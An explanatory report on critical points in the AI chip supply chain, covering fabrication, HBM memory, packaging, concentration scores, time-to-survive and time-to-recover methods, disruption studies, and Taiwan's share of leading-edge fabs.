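# Critical points in the AI chip supply chain and early signs of disruption

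## How an AI chip is made and what can stop production

An AI accelerator is a chip package for AI computation, such as a graphics processing unit (GPU) from Nvidia or a tensor processing unit (TPU) from Google. AI companies train and run their models on many thousands of these packages at once. No company makes one from start to finish. Nvidia, the largest seller, designs its chips but buys the silicon and memory from other firms and pays others to package, test and assemble them. Only a handful of firms can do the work at several stages, and they are often close together. The OECD's *Mapping the semiconductor value chain* found that critical inputs are concentrated in particular regions.

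A critical node is a supplier, place or resource that nobody could replace quickly and whose loss would stop or sharply cut AI chip output. Governments that depend on these chips want to know where the critical nodes are and whether export licences, customs data and company spending plans show any sign of trouble before deliveries stop.

### From design to data centre

Nvidia's current platform, Vera Rubin, is one example. Nvidia announced in November 2026 that volume shipments had begun. Customers buy it as a rack, a cabinet about the size of a large refrigerator. The Korean reporter 박 (2026) listed the rack's main contents in *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'*: 72 Rubin GPUs, 36 general-purpose processors and 576 stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), eight to a GPU.

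A fab, or chip factory, prints many copies of a circuit on a silicon disc called a wafer. The copies are then cut apart, and each one is called a die. In an AI chip, the logic die does the computing, and a stack of memory chips beside it, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), feeds it data quickly.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Main countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Engineers' work, design software | Patterns for every layer of the chip | United States; software from US and German firms |
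| Wafer fabrication | Blank wafers, chemicals, gases, electricity | Wafers full of logic dies | Taiwan; some in South Korea and the United States |
| Memory | Memory wafers | HBM stacks | South Korea; also the US firm Micron |
| Packaging | Logic dies, HBM, wiring layer, base (substrate) | One accelerator package | Taiwan; growing in South Korea and the United States |
| Testing | Wafers, then packages | Parts that work | Taiwan |
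| Server assembly | Accelerators, boards, cooling, networking | Tested racks | Taiwan, and Taiwanese firms' plants abroad |
| Power connection | Racks, a building, a grid or on-site supply | Running computers | Wherever the data centre stands |

Design starts years before a chip ships. Engineers draw and check the circuits in specialised software, for which Nvidia's partners include Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens. A design has to suit one fab's manufacturing process, so the designer and the fab start talking early. TSMC (2025), the Taiwanese contract chipmaker that fabricates Rubin, said on its third-quarter 2025 earnings call that these talks start up to three years ahead.

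Fabrication consists mostly of repeating the same steps for each layer of the chip. The fab projects a pattern onto the wafer with light, etches it, and adds material. *Understanding Lead Times*, from the trade association ECIA, estimates 1 to 1.5 days per layer and as many as 100 layers for a 5 nm chip (the nanometre figure names a generation of chipmaking technology). That would mean 100 days or more, but the estimate leaves out EUV lithography, which prints the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet light and which TSMC uses. Vera Rubin uses both 5 nm and 3 nm processes. In *TSMC 3nm Wafer Shipments Pushed Into Q1 2023, 2.5 Years After N5*, the analysis firm SemiAnalysis put 5 nm at about three months in 2021 and expected 3 nm to take much longer.

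Memory makers work in parallel. The Investor (2026) reported in June that SK hynix, Samsung and Micron would all supply HBM for the platform. ECIA estimates that chips of all kinds take from 12 weeks to more than six months to go from bare wafer to tested part, and dense memory is at the slow end of that range.

Advanced packaging joins the dies and the memory side by side on a finely wired layer. TSMC calls its version CoWoS. In the *Methodology* for its chip data, the research group Epoch AI allows one to four weeks for testing and cutting up the wafer, then about eight weeks for packaging, final assembly and final test.

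Server and rack assembly is less specialized than the earlier steps and involves far more firms. A single Vera Rubin rack has 1.3 million components, according to the news site Domino Theory. Nvidia (2026) said in May that its partners were building the platform in more than 350 factories across 30 countries, and it says 25 of the sites that make and join rack components are in Taiwan. Firms such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron assemble the servers. ASUS (2026), another assembler, tests each server and then the whole rack, switching the power on and off, running it under stress and leaving it on for long periods to find weak parts. Nvidia took one month to go from its first production rack to a customer delivery. Nvidia acknowledged in its *2026 Annual Report* (2026) that a missing part can still hold up everything around it.

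Then the rack needs electricity. Nvidia says construction on a prepared site takes about six months, or as little as 14 days with factory-built containers, but that covers only the computers and their cooling. Its annual report describes building new generating and grid capacity as a "complex, multi-year process", so a customer can have finished accelerators and no power to run them.

### Counting back from the shipping date

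The scarce inputs in an accelerator that ships today were used months ago. Epoch AI estimates that the fab makes the logic dies about 16 weeks before shipment and that packaging happens about 8 weeks before. The designer has to buy the HBM before packaging begins, because it is attached during that step.

Epoch's *Methodology* gives a different figure for logic, 10 weeks, with a range of 8 to 14, and counts a wafer on the day it leaves the fab. The two figures can be reconciled, because a wafer that spends three months in the fab and leaves 10 weeks before shipment is about halfway through the fab 16 weeks before shipment.

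A disruption takes longer to reach customers if the fab can finish the wafers already inside. If an earthquake ruined every wafer in a fab, including those about to leave, accelerator shipments would start to fall after about 10 weeks, based on Epoch's timing. If the fab instead stopped taking in new wafers but finished those inside, shipments would start to fall about three months later than that. Inventories lengthen the delay further. Nvidia held $21.4 billion of inventory in January 2026, and Epoch cites a Reuters report that about 700,000 of its older H200 accelerators were in stock at the end of 2025.

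### Bottlenecks and chokepoints

A bottleneck is the input that currently limits output. A chokepoint is an input that one firm or state could withhold, whether or not it is also a bottleneck. People use the words interchangeably, which leads them to watch the wrong inputs.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) was the bottleneck in the second half of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), the four big American chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) took nearly all of the world's supply, and the three HBM makers had effectively sold out. Designers could not get more accelerators made in that period by spending more, because no more memory was available.

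Advanced logic was a chokepoint because TSMC makes about 90% of it, and a designer that lost access to TSMC would have had almost no other supplier. But the same four designers used only about 12% of the total in 2025 by one Epoch estimate and 10% by another. Phones, PCs and networking gear took most of the rest, so a designer that wanted more wafers could outbid a phone maker for them.

An input can be both a chokepoint and a bottleneck. CoWoS packaging was both around the start of 2025, because TSMC controlled it and the four designers were using nearly all of it. Bottlenecks also change over time. The packaging shortage eased during 2025 as TSMC added capacity, while memory supply tightened, and Epoch expects advanced logic to become a more serious limit as accelerators shift to 3 nm. High prices and long queues are fairly reliable signs of a bottleneck, but they don't reveal chokepoints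 with spare capacity, which analysts have to find by asking who else could make the part.

### Why a finished factory is not yet a supplier

The obvious remedy for either problem is a second source. Companies usually announce an opening date for a new plant, but usable supply comes later, because the plant must first reach an adequate yield and its products must pass qualification.

Yield is the share of output that works. Epoch puts it at 50% to 85% for logic dies at advanced process generations, with bigger dies doing worse. Packaging has a yield of its own, 95% to 99% for the mature form of CoWoS, and failure there is expensive because a bad package takes its good die and good memory with it. For an accelerator with one logic die, Epoch's formula comes to:

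wafers needed = accelerators ÷ (dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

If a wafer holds 60 dies, an illustrative figure, an experienced producer with yields of 80% and 95% needs about 219 wafers to make 10,000 accelerators. A newcomer with yields of 50% and 80% needs about 417, nearly twice as many, from the same machines. Experienced firms can have yield problems too. Low-yielding material for Blackwell, the generation before Rubin, reduced Nvidia's gross margins in the second quarter of its 2025 financial year.

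Qualification is the testing a customer does to confirm that a part from a given supplier works in its product, reliably and in volume. The customer will not use the part until it has approved it, even if the supplier can already make it. TrendForce, a market tracker, estimated in *Manufacturers Anticipate Completion of NVIDIA's HBM3e Verification by 1Q24* (2023) that the process takes about two quarters for HBM. SK hynix, the market leader, sent out samples of its HBM3E memory in August 2023 and began mass production in March 2024, according to TweakTown's *SK hynix supplies 'early' HBM4 samples, testing will take longer than HBM3E*.

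A customer can also delay production by changing its requirements. In the third quarter of 2025, Nvidia raised the speed it required of HBM4, the memory for Rubin, and all three makers had to change their designs. TrendForce (2026) reported in January that they were resubmitting samples. Strong demand for Blackwell also led Nvidia to adjust Rubin's schedule. TrendForce's *HBM4 Mass Production Delayed to End of 1Q26 By Spec Upgrades* (2026) estimated that the two changes pushed mass production to the end of the first quarter of 2026 at the earliest. A new entrant should expect worse delays, because these were established suppliers with running factories and a customer who badly wanted the product.

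A logic chip fab normally spends about a year in trial output, called risk production, before it makes a new process generation in volume. Even then, the wafers take months to make. TSMC planned to start 3 nm volume production in the second half of 2022 and told investors to expect the revenue in early 2023. Moving an existing chip to another company's fab also requires redesign, since the circuits have to fit the new process. Nvidia lists the cost and delay of qualifying a new foundry (a fab that makes chips for other firms) among the risks in its annual report.

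### Five ways supply fails

Accidents and natural disasters give the least warning. Nvidia's list includes earthquakes, fires, heat waves and cybersecurity incidents, any of which can suddenly close a plant. The damage depends on what was in the plant and how long its tools take to repair.

A war or blockade can cut off a region whose factories are undamaged, or raise costs at factories far from the fighting. On its first-quarter 2026 earnings call, TSMC warned that the situation in the Middle East would probably raise the prices of certain chemicals and gases, but said it was too early to tell by how much.

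Governments can legally restrict exports of both finished chips and the parts needed to make them. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, an accelerator made for the Chinese market. The factories had already made the chips, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for excess stock and purchase commitments. American controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which took effect in December 2024, effectively closed the Chinese market to the memory makers and left Chinese accelerator designers short of a part they could not easily replace.

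Sometimes supply falls short only because demand exceeds capacity. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in April 2026 that the company does not normally add capacity to a process generation once it has reached its target, but was making an exception for 3 nm because of AI. The new output will be slow to arrive. TrendForce's *TSMC N3 Tightens on AI Demand* (2026) puts the start of volume production in the second half of 2027 at a fab in Arizona and in 2028 at one in Kumamoto, Japan. Adding capacity for lesser-known parts takes as long. Kinsus, a Taiwanese maker of the substrates under the chips, aims to have its extra capacity for Nvidia in place by the third quarter of 2028.

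The slowest failure is underinvestment after a slump. Suppliers with idle machines and thin profits stop building new capacity, which does no visible harm for a year or two because there is capacity to spare. When demand returns, ECIA warns that lead times (the wait between an order and its delivery) can take years to come back down if the recovery needs new equipment and clean rooms. Large buyers can reduce the danger by sharing the supplier's risk. Nvidia's agreements with the packaging firm Amkor, worth nearly $3 billion, include prepayments, and customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK hynix.

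### Leading and lagging indicators

A leading indicator changes before the event it is meant to predict, and a lagging indicator changes afterwards. An indicator's "lead time" is the interval between the signal and the event. Spending on new plants can lead a shortage by years. Accelerator sales lag most of the troubles that cause them to fall, because chips spend weeks in fabrication and packaging before they are sold. When Epoch works out which inputs a quarter's sales used, it assigns about two-thirds of the packaging and memory, and 77% of the logic, to the previous quarter.

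The same number can be a leading indicator of one event and a lagging indicator of another. TSMC's revenue from 3 nm wafers is a lagging indicator of trouble inside its fabs, because TSMC books the revenue when finished wafers leave. The same revenue is a leading indicator of accelerator shipments, by about 10 weeks.

Earlier signals tend to be weaker. Nvidia cautions that publicly announced plans to buy its products are often non-binding. Trade gossip comes out before company accounts but is less reliable. In November 2026 udn's *後黃仁勳時代 GPU平台推進出現雜音 輝達VR傳延後放量牽動台鏈*, a Taiwanese news report, relayed industry talk that a shortage of HBM4 had pushed Vera Rubin's volume ramp into the first half of 2027. On 1 December Nvidia vice president Ian Buck put shipments at more than 1,000 racks a month, 박 reported, which would be at least 72,000 GPUs if every rack is the 72-GPU model. Buck's figure is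 later and far more specific than the anonymous talk, though it comes from the seller. It makes a general delay hard to believe but does not rule out a memory shortage, because Nvidia might have shipped even more racks if it had had more HBM4.

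## How to measure which suppliers and places matter most

No government can watch the makers of all 1.3 million components in a Vera Rubin rack, so analysts usually shorten the list by market share. Market shares are a sensible start because they are fairly easy to find and identify monopolies, but they don't show how long production could continue without a supplier or how long it would take to replace one. Methods that researchers developed with the carmaker Ford provide much of this missing information.

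### Scoring concentration

Competition authorities use the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) when they review mergers. To compute it, square each supplier's percentage share of the market and add the squares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A monopoly scores 10,000 (100 squared), and ten equal firms score 1,000. US agencies call a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

For the three HBM makers, with shares of 57%, 22% and 21%, the score is:

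57² + 22² + 21² = 3,249 + 484 + 441 = 4,174

Because the score squares each firm's market share, the leader contributes 78% of the score with 57% of the market. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce it. Here that number is 2.4, so the market is more concentrated than a count of three suppliers suggests.

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, scored the whole AI supply chain this way, with values as of July 2026. For HBM, he gives only the total score and the leader's share, about 57%. The only whole-number shares that add up to the remaining 43% and produce his total are 22% and 21%.

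| Market | Leading share | HHI | Shares counted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of leading AI models | 19% (top firm) | about 1,150 | Firm |
| Cloud computing | 63% (top three firms) | 1,410 | Firm |
| Chip design software | 74% (top three firms) | 2,030 | Firm |
| HBM | about 57% (top firm) | 4,174 | Firm |
| CoWoS packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | Firm |
| Gallium, a metal used in some chips | 99% (China) | 9,804 | Country |
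| EUV lithography machines | 100% (ASML, a Dutch firm) | about 10,000 | Firm |

Akimitsu concludes that the supply chain becomes more concentrated from AI models back towards raw materials, while regulators mostly study the models. The broad pattern is right, but concentration rises less steadily than he describes. Copper mining, at the far end of the chain, has a concentration score of 1,206, which is lower than the score for cloud computing.

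Market trackers often group small suppliers as "others". Akimitsu includes them in the market total but does not square their combined share, which in effect assumes that each one is tiny. His scores are therefore minimums. This makes little difference in packaging, where TSMC's 90% share alone gives 8,100 and the score would rise only to 8,200 if one firm held the remaining 10%.

He also grades each figure by how directly anyone observed it. A "measured" figure comes from a primary count or an official statistic, such as the US Geological Survey's data on gallium output by country. A "derived" figure is calculated from measured ones. A "modeled" figure is an estimate with stated assumptions, and a "proxy" replaces something that nobody has counted, such as cloud companies' revenue used in place of their installed computing capacity. Several of the chip figures are estimates from analysts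 and market trackers, so small differences between scores mean little. If the true HBM shares were 60%, 20% and 20%, the HBM score would be 4,400.

At least one share in Akimitsu's table of 2025 market figures is older than 2025. The table puts 92% of leading-edge logic fabrication in Taiwan, but that number comes from a 2021 report by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. It may still be roughly right, but it isn't evidence about 2025. Akimitsu's sources for ASML's monopoly date from 2021 and 2022, which matters less because a rival selling EUV machines would be easy to notice.

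Mixing firms and countries is a bigger problem. Gallium's score of 9,804 is calculated by country and HBM's 4,174 by company, so the two don't belong in one ranking. Grouping HBM makers by home country raises the score to about 6,600, because SK hynix and Samsung are both South Korean. The gap is larger for developers of leading AI models, for which Akimitsu reports about 490 by firm in 2025 and more than 5,000 by country.

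Whether to measure concentration by company, country or plant location depends on the risk. A bankruptcy removes one company, while an export ban can stop every company in a country. The damage from an earthquake depends on where the plants are, which a company's share of the world market does not show. An earthquake could disrupt more of TSMC's 90% share of CoWoS if the company packaged all its chips in one city than if it spread the work across three continents.

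### Why a cheap part can stop production

Large manufacturers have tended to focus their monitoring on the parts that cost them the most. Some algebra shows why this is a mistake.

Let C be the cost of making one unit of a product. If the maker uses a quantity x of some input at price p, that input's share of the cost is θ = px ÷ C. Now let the price rise by Δp while everything else stays the same. The cost of the product rises by xΔp, and as a fraction of the original cost that is:

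ΔC ÷ C = xΔp ÷ C = (px ÷ C) × (Δp ÷ p) = θ × (Δp ÷ p)

When the price of an input rises, the percentage rise in the product's cost equals the input's share of that cost times the percentage rise in the input's price. Akimitsu derives this formula for small price changes, assuming the maker minimizes costs. If the maker cannot change the quantities of inputs it uses, the formula holds for price changes of any size. If the maker can switch to something else, the product's cost rises by less than the formula gives.

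Suppose an accelerator costs $10,000 to make and needs $1 worth of a refined metal, a cost share of 0.01% (both dollar figures are illustrative). If the metal's price rises tenfold, the accelerator costs $9 more, or 0.09%. If high-bandwidth memory (HBM) were 40% of the cost, a price rise of only 50% would add $2,000, or 20%.

If a chip cannot work without a metal and that metal is unavailable, the maker produces nothing, so a shortage of one dollar's worth of material can hold up a $10,000 product. Akimitsu counts gallium among these metals and argues that shortages of the minerals in AI hardware threaten production, while their price hardly matters.

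The same arithmetic gives chipmakers some protection in an ordinary shortage. They can pay ten times the normal price for a trace material with little effect on their total costs, while buyers with thinner margins drop out. An export ban is more dangerous because offering more money does not lift it. China imposed such a ban on gallium exports to the United States in 2024.

### What market shares leave out

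Cobalt refining and tungsten production have almost identical scores, 6,241 and 6,242, and China has about 79% of each, but the risks differ because tungsten is harder to replace. According to Akimitsu, cobalt-free batteries took more than 55% of the electric-vehicle market in 2025, and recovered scrap equals a quarter of US cobalt consumption. The available substitutes for tungsten only reduce the amount users need.

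The HHI leaves out several things besides substitutes, including stocks and spare capacity. The score is the same for a buyer with a year's supply in a warehouse as for a buyer with none. It also doesn't show how much of a failed rival's output a supplier could replace. A supplier with 10% of the market could replace a good part of it if many of its machines were idle, but none if its capacity were already fully booked.

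The time it takes to replace a supply also matters. Akimitsu gives electricity no score because no single firm or country controls it, yet a typical new US power plant waits about five years for a grid connection. Gallium has one of the highest scores but might be easier to replace than that score suggests. It is a by-product of making alumina, the raw material for aluminium, and Western plants refine about a third of the world's alumina while recovering almost none of the gallium in it. To recover it, they would need additional equipment but no new mines.

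Akimitsu found that, for every mineral with reported reserves, concentration was lowest for reserves and highest for processing. Graphite's concentration score is 1,833 for reserves and 8,649 for processing. Because reserves are more widely spread, other countries could build the missing processing capacity, but this would take years and so wouldn't help in an emergency.

Economists have an older objection to the index, which is that a firm with a large market share may still be unable to raise its price if rivals can enter easily or its customer is also powerful. For example, HBM has only three makers, yet all of them redesigned HBM4 to suit Nvidia. Akimitsu accepts the general point but answers that he defined his markets around steps that buyers cannot bypass. That is convincing for EUV machines, but he had to judge separately whether buyers had substitutes, and a high HHI cannot confirm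 that judgement.

### Time to survive and time to recover

In 2011, floods in Thailand disrupted one of Ford's second-tier suppliers (a company that supplies a direct supplier), and Ford had to halt worldwide production of one of its most profitable product lines. *Identifying Risks and Mitigating Disruptions in the Automotive Supply Chain* (Simchi-Levi, Schmidt and colleagues, 2015) describes a three-year project by university researchers and Ford staff to find other weak points in Ford's supply chain.

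They worked with two lengths of time and put off asking how likely a fire or flood was at each site. Nobody can estimate the odds of rare events well, and the damage often depends on how long a site is out of action, whatever the cause.

Time to recover is how long a site takes to return to full function after a disruption. According to the trade publication SCDigest, recovery can also mean replacing the site's output elsewhere, so if another plant could make up the volume in three weeks by adding a second shift, the time to recover is three weeks. Time to survive is the longest the whole system can keep going without losing output once the site is down. Production is safe if time to survive is longer than time to recover.

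An invented example shows how they fit together. A packaging plant uses 1,000 substrates a week and has 4,000 in stock. Supplier A delivers 700 a week and supplier B delivers 300. A fire closes supplier A. Supplier B can make another 200 a week straight away, which leaves the plant short by 500 a week, so:

time to survive = 4,000 ÷ 500 = 8 weeks

Supplier A needs 20 weeks to rebuild its line and pass the customer's tests again. The plant runs normally for 8 weeks, then at half speed for 12, and loses 12 × 500 = 6,000 packages. With 10,000 substrates in stock, it would lose none. The HHI of its supply is 70² + 30² = 5,800 at either stock level.

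The answer depends heavily on the recovery time. If supplier A had promised to be back in eight weeks, the plant would have expected no loss. Simchi-Levi and colleagues warn that suppliers may be too optimistic about how fast they can recover, so they first calculated time to survive, using data on stocks and alternative sources. For many suppliers, it was less than a week. Ford could then limit its detailed questions about recovery to the suppliers where a wrong answer would do harm.

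They then ran a model that removed each site in turn for as long as it would take to recover. For each loss, the model calculated the least damaging response by moving stock, switching suppliers and idling some plants, and recorded the output Ford would still lose. Of 4,534 sites, 2,773 had no effect and 408 had a very large effect. Some of the large exposures were in parts on which Ford spent relatively little, as the cost-share arithmetic would suggest.

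The method has produced at least one good forecast. In February 2020, Simchi-Levi and a co-author used it to predict that the pandemic would force US and European factories to slow or close in mid-March, and many did, according to Purdue University's *Predicting the Path to Supply-Chain Recovery* (2026). Purdue hired Simchi-Levi in January 2026, so it has a reason to celebrate the success, but the date of the prediction is on record. A manufacturer also told MIT News that it had increased its inventory wherever time to recover exceeded time to survive.

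*Disruption Risk Mitigation in Supply Chains* (Gao, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2019) notes that the original approach simplifies by treating recovery times as fixed and removing at most one site at a time. The Ford version could remove several sites together, but an analyst still had to choose which ones. These simplifications matter a great deal for AI chips because an earthquake in Taiwan could stop logic fabrication, packaging and testing on the same day, and the firms that would normally help each other recover would all be waiting for the same repair crews.

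Governments also have difficulty because information about companies' inventories is mostly private. A total in dollars, like the inventory figure in Nvidia's accounts, cannot be converted into weeks' supply of memory or substrates, so officials who want to know the time to survive will have to ask the companies.

### How far the damage spreads

Most of the evidence that a small supplier can do outsized harm comes from natural disasters, because they strike firms more or less at random. In *Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks*, Barrot and Sauvagnat (2016) studied 41 major disasters in the United States between 1978 and 2013. They mapped who supplied whom using disclosures from listed American companies, which have to name any customer that provides more than 10% of their sales. They then compared customers that had a supplier in a disaster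 area with customers that did not, leaving out supplier-customer pairs headquartered within 300 miles of each other so that the same disaster would be unlikely to hit both.

Barrot and Sauvagnat found that a disaster at a supplier reduced the customer's sales growth by 2 to 3 percentage points, against an average growth rate of about 10%. The effect depended on how hard the supplier was to replace. They called a supplier "specific" if it sold differentiated goods, spent heavily on research or held many patents. The customer's growth fell by 3 to 5 points when a specific supplier was hit, compared with 2 points or less for other suppliers, a drop that was usually indistinguishable from zero.

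These effects are large for such small suppliers. The suppliers' sales growth fell by about 4 points, and they accounted for only about 2.5% of their customers' cost of goods sold, though the two economists say this is probably an underestimate. If the damage had been passed on in proportion to cost, the customers' sales growth would have fallen by about 0.1 points. Across the sample, each dollar of sales that suppliers lost led to $2.40 of lost sales among their customers, with no later rebound to suggest that buyers had merely delayed their purchases.

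Suppliers' sales growth fell in the quarter after a disaster, while their customers' growth fell most about four quarters after it. This lag is useful for anyone who wants a warning. Both figures compare sales with the same quarter a year earlier, which makes the timing somewhat less precise, but the effect on customers clearly came later.

Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2020) studied a single, much larger shock, the Japanese earthquake of March 2011. They used a credit agency's records of the suppliers and customers of about half of all Japanese firms. They compared sales growth at firms one, two or more supply-chain links from those in the disaster area with growth at more distant firms.

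| Link to firms in the disaster area | Fall in sales growth, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Customers | 3.8 |
| Suppliers | 3.1 |
| Customers' customers | 2.8 |
| Suppliers' suppliers | 2.1 |

The four worst-hit prefectures produced only 4.6% of Japan's output. Carvalho and colleagues use an economic model to estimate that the disaster reduced national growth by 0.47 percentage points in the following year. The estimated loss falls to 0.21 points without supply links between the disaster area and the rest of the country. The links therefore more than doubled the estimated damage, although this comparison depends more on the model than the figures for individual firms do.

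The harm to suppliers is easy to overlook. If packaging stopped, HBM makers would lose sales even though their own factories were fine.

Neither study is about AI chips, and sales growth fell by only a few percentage points, so most of the firms in these samples evidently found some way to cope. An accelerator designer that lost its only source of logic dies would do far worse than the average customer in either study. The American disasters each lasted less than 30 days. Barrot and Sauvagnat suggest on VoxEU that their results would plausibly extend to strikes and other problems at a single firm, but a blockade of several months is well outside anything they measured.

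### Mapping who depends on whom

All of these methods need a list of suppliers, which companies seldom publish. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (November 2026), Cen, Gailmard and colleagues released a public dataset built from news articles, press releases and company blogs. They started with 36 providers of AI models, searched Google for their deals month by month from November 2022, and used a language model to extract relationships from more than 13,000 documents. After cleaning, the network had 4,520 organisations and 37,472 ties, including sales, investments and partnerships.

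Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic had the most ties. TSMC came first when Cen and colleagues considered only supply ties and ranked organisations by how far upstream they sit. To find chokepoints, they grouped organisations that deal mainly with each other into clusters, then counted each organisation's connections to other clusters. In computing hardware, Nvidia had 165 of these connections, AMD had 48 and TSMC, in eighth place, had 27.

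No HBM maker ranked in the top ten, and neither did ASML, the only source of EUV machines. The count measures how many partners a company has, so it can miss companies that nobody can replace. ASML has a low count because it sells EUV machines to only a handful of chipmakers, however badly they need them.

The dataset also has an HHI, but it isn't directly comparable with Akimitsu's because it runs from 0 to 1 and is calculated from counts of documented relationships, not market shares. Computing hardware has the highest score of the categories Cen and colleagues measured, at 0.054 (540 on the usual scale), but they expect that revenue shares would show more concentration.

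A tie shown on the map is probably real. Cen and colleagues checked 50 at random and confirmed every detail of 45; they could no longer check the source for four, and one had the wrong status. Coverage is thinner for chemicals, machine parts and substrates, where many of the obscure suppliers are, because the search began with AI model companies, used English and skipped pages behind paywalls. About 80% of the ties appear in only one document. The map is a good source of leads, and an analyst can add more starting companies to it, but a supplier's absence from it is no evidence that the supplier is unimportant.

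### A checklist for judging a node

1. How much of the world's accelerator output needs this input, and could designers do without it? Ignore its price at this stage.
2. Who supplies it? Count shares by company, by country and by plant location, and note who estimated them and for what year.
3. How much more could the other suppliers make within a few weeks, using plants that customers have already approved?
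4. How many weeks would stocks last after counting that extra output? This is the time to survive.
5. How long would full replacement take, including construction, yield and customer testing? This is the time to recover. Try the calculation again with double the supplier's own estimate.
6. What else would the same event stop? If the backup supplier is on the same fault line or under the same government, leave it out and repeat steps 3 to 5.

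A supplier or place is critical if a large share of accelerators needs what it provides and its time to recover is much longer than the supply chain's time to survive without it.

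## Leading-edge chip factories and their concentration in Taiwan

A leading-edge fab makes logic dies on the newest process generations, which at the end of 2026 are 3 nm and 2 nm. Customers pay for a new generation because it does more computing per watt. TSMC said in July that its future A14 process will run 10% to 15% faster than the 2 nm process at the same power, or use 25% to 30% less power at the same speed (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026).

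### Why so few firms make the newest chips

The obvious barrier is cost. The Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, a US trade body, estimated that an advanced logic fab costs $30 billion to $40 billion to build and run for ten years, including land and machines (BCG and SIA, 2021). TSMC's capital budget for 2026 alone is $60 billion to $64 billion, about five times the 2025 revenue of its nearest rival, Samsung's contract chipmaking business ($12.6 billion, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC rides AI wave to net nearly 70% of global foundry market* (2026)). Two other large foundries, UMC and GlobalFoundries, chose not to compete at the leading edge (Hoover Institution, 2023).

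A newcomer with enough money would still lack experience. Engineers raise yield by repeatedly running wafers, finding defects and changing steps in the process, so the firm with the most customers learns fastest. TSMC is already making test memory arrays on its A14 process, with a yield close to 90%, although volume production is not due until 2028. The company says that developing a process, building the capacity and reaching high volume now takes five to seven years.

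A fab also needs repair crews, chemical suppliers and experienced engineers nearby. In June TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, dismissed attempts to build rival clusters in South Korea and Arizona (Chen, 2026, *TSMC chairman dismisses rival cluster pushes, says Taiwan's supply chain remains unmatched*). Wei has an interest in saying so, but SemiAnalysis found that 87% of TSMC's employees work in Taiwan, which supports his view.

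Subsidies helped build the cluster. Taiwan's government made semiconductors a priority in 1974. BCG and SIA estimated in 2021 that its incentives covered 25% to 30% of the ten-year cost of a new fab, compared with 10% to 15% in the United States and Europe. The US government has since narrowed that gap with $39 billion in grants and a 25% tax credit.

### Where "92 percent" comes from

In 2019, Taiwan had 92% of the world's factory capacity for logic chips below 10 nm, and South Korea had the other 8%. BCG and SIA published the 92% figure in April 2021, and Akimitsu also used it. Politicians and journalists often describe it more loosely, saying that Taiwan makes 92% of the world's most advanced chips.

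Intel was making 10 nm chips at the time, so setting the cut-off just below 10 nm left the United States with no share. The category made up only 2% of the world's wafer capacity, and the data predate volume production of every process that current accelerators use.

A better estimate for 5 nm and below is that Taiwan probably has between 81% and 90% of the current world total, with most of the rest in South Korea and the United States. Epoch AI puts TSMC's share at about 90%, and Taiwan's can't be higher because no other company makes such chips there. SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 90% of TSMC's total capacity is in Taiwan. If that also holds at 5 nm and below, Taiwan's share is at least 90% of 90%, or 81%.

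Estimates of Taiwan's share of advanced chip capacity vary. SemiAnalysis puts it above 90%, while TrendForce's figure for 2023, reported in I-Connect007's *China, US Bolster Semiconductor Independence*, was nearly 80% for 7 nm and newer. Production for the newest accelerators is more concentrated. TSMC makes all its 3 nm and 2 nm chips in Taiwan and won't start making them elsewhere before the second half of 2027.

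TSMC's share of the whole foundry market is lower, though it reached a record 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). That market includes old processes and leaves out the chips Intel makes for itself, so this share is a poor guide to who could replace TSMC.

### What the alternatives can make now

Samsung and Intel are closer to TSMC in technology than in volume. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) found that both had 2 nm-class chips on the market in the first quarter of 2026, while TSMC's first was not expected until the third quarter. The fourth contender is Rapidus, a Japanese start-up backed by the country's government.

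| Firm | Newest process | What AI customers can get from it |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC | 2 nm, in volume since late 2025 | Accelerators in volume for Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD, mostly at 4 nm and 3 nm |
| Samsung | 2 nm; a phone processor is on sale | A contract from Tesla, signed in 2025, for its AI6 chip |
| Intel | 18A, a 2 nm-class process; a laptop processor is on sale | Mainly Intel's own processors; also packaging that competes with CoWoS |
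| Rapidus | 2 nm test transistors, shown in 2025 | Nothing in volume; it has been aiming for 2027 |

Intel's product is a laptop processor and Samsung's is a phone processor. They show that the processes work, but an accelerator's much larger dies would have lower yields, and its designer would first have to adapt and requalify the chip. Wei said in October that every AI customer was working with TSMC, according to NOWnews' *台積電法說會重點一次看！營收、獲利單季新高 德州擴廠有新進展* (2026). These customers may also use other manufacturers, as Tesla's contract with Samsung shows. But no other company could take over production of Rubin or Google's TPUs within months.

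### Demand has overtaken supply

In 2025 the four big accelerator designers used only about a tenth of advanced logic output and could outbid phone makers for more. The capacity they can take from other buyers is shrinking. The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* (2026) reported SemiAnalysis estimates that AI would take just under 60% of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD were all moving to 3 nm at about the same time.

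SemiAnalysis calculated that shifting a quarter of the 3 nm wafers then used for smartphones to AI would yield about 700,000 more Rubin GPUs. If the 2027 forecast is right, phones and all other non-AI products will together get only 14% of 3 nm output, so AI chip designers will have few other buyers to outbid.

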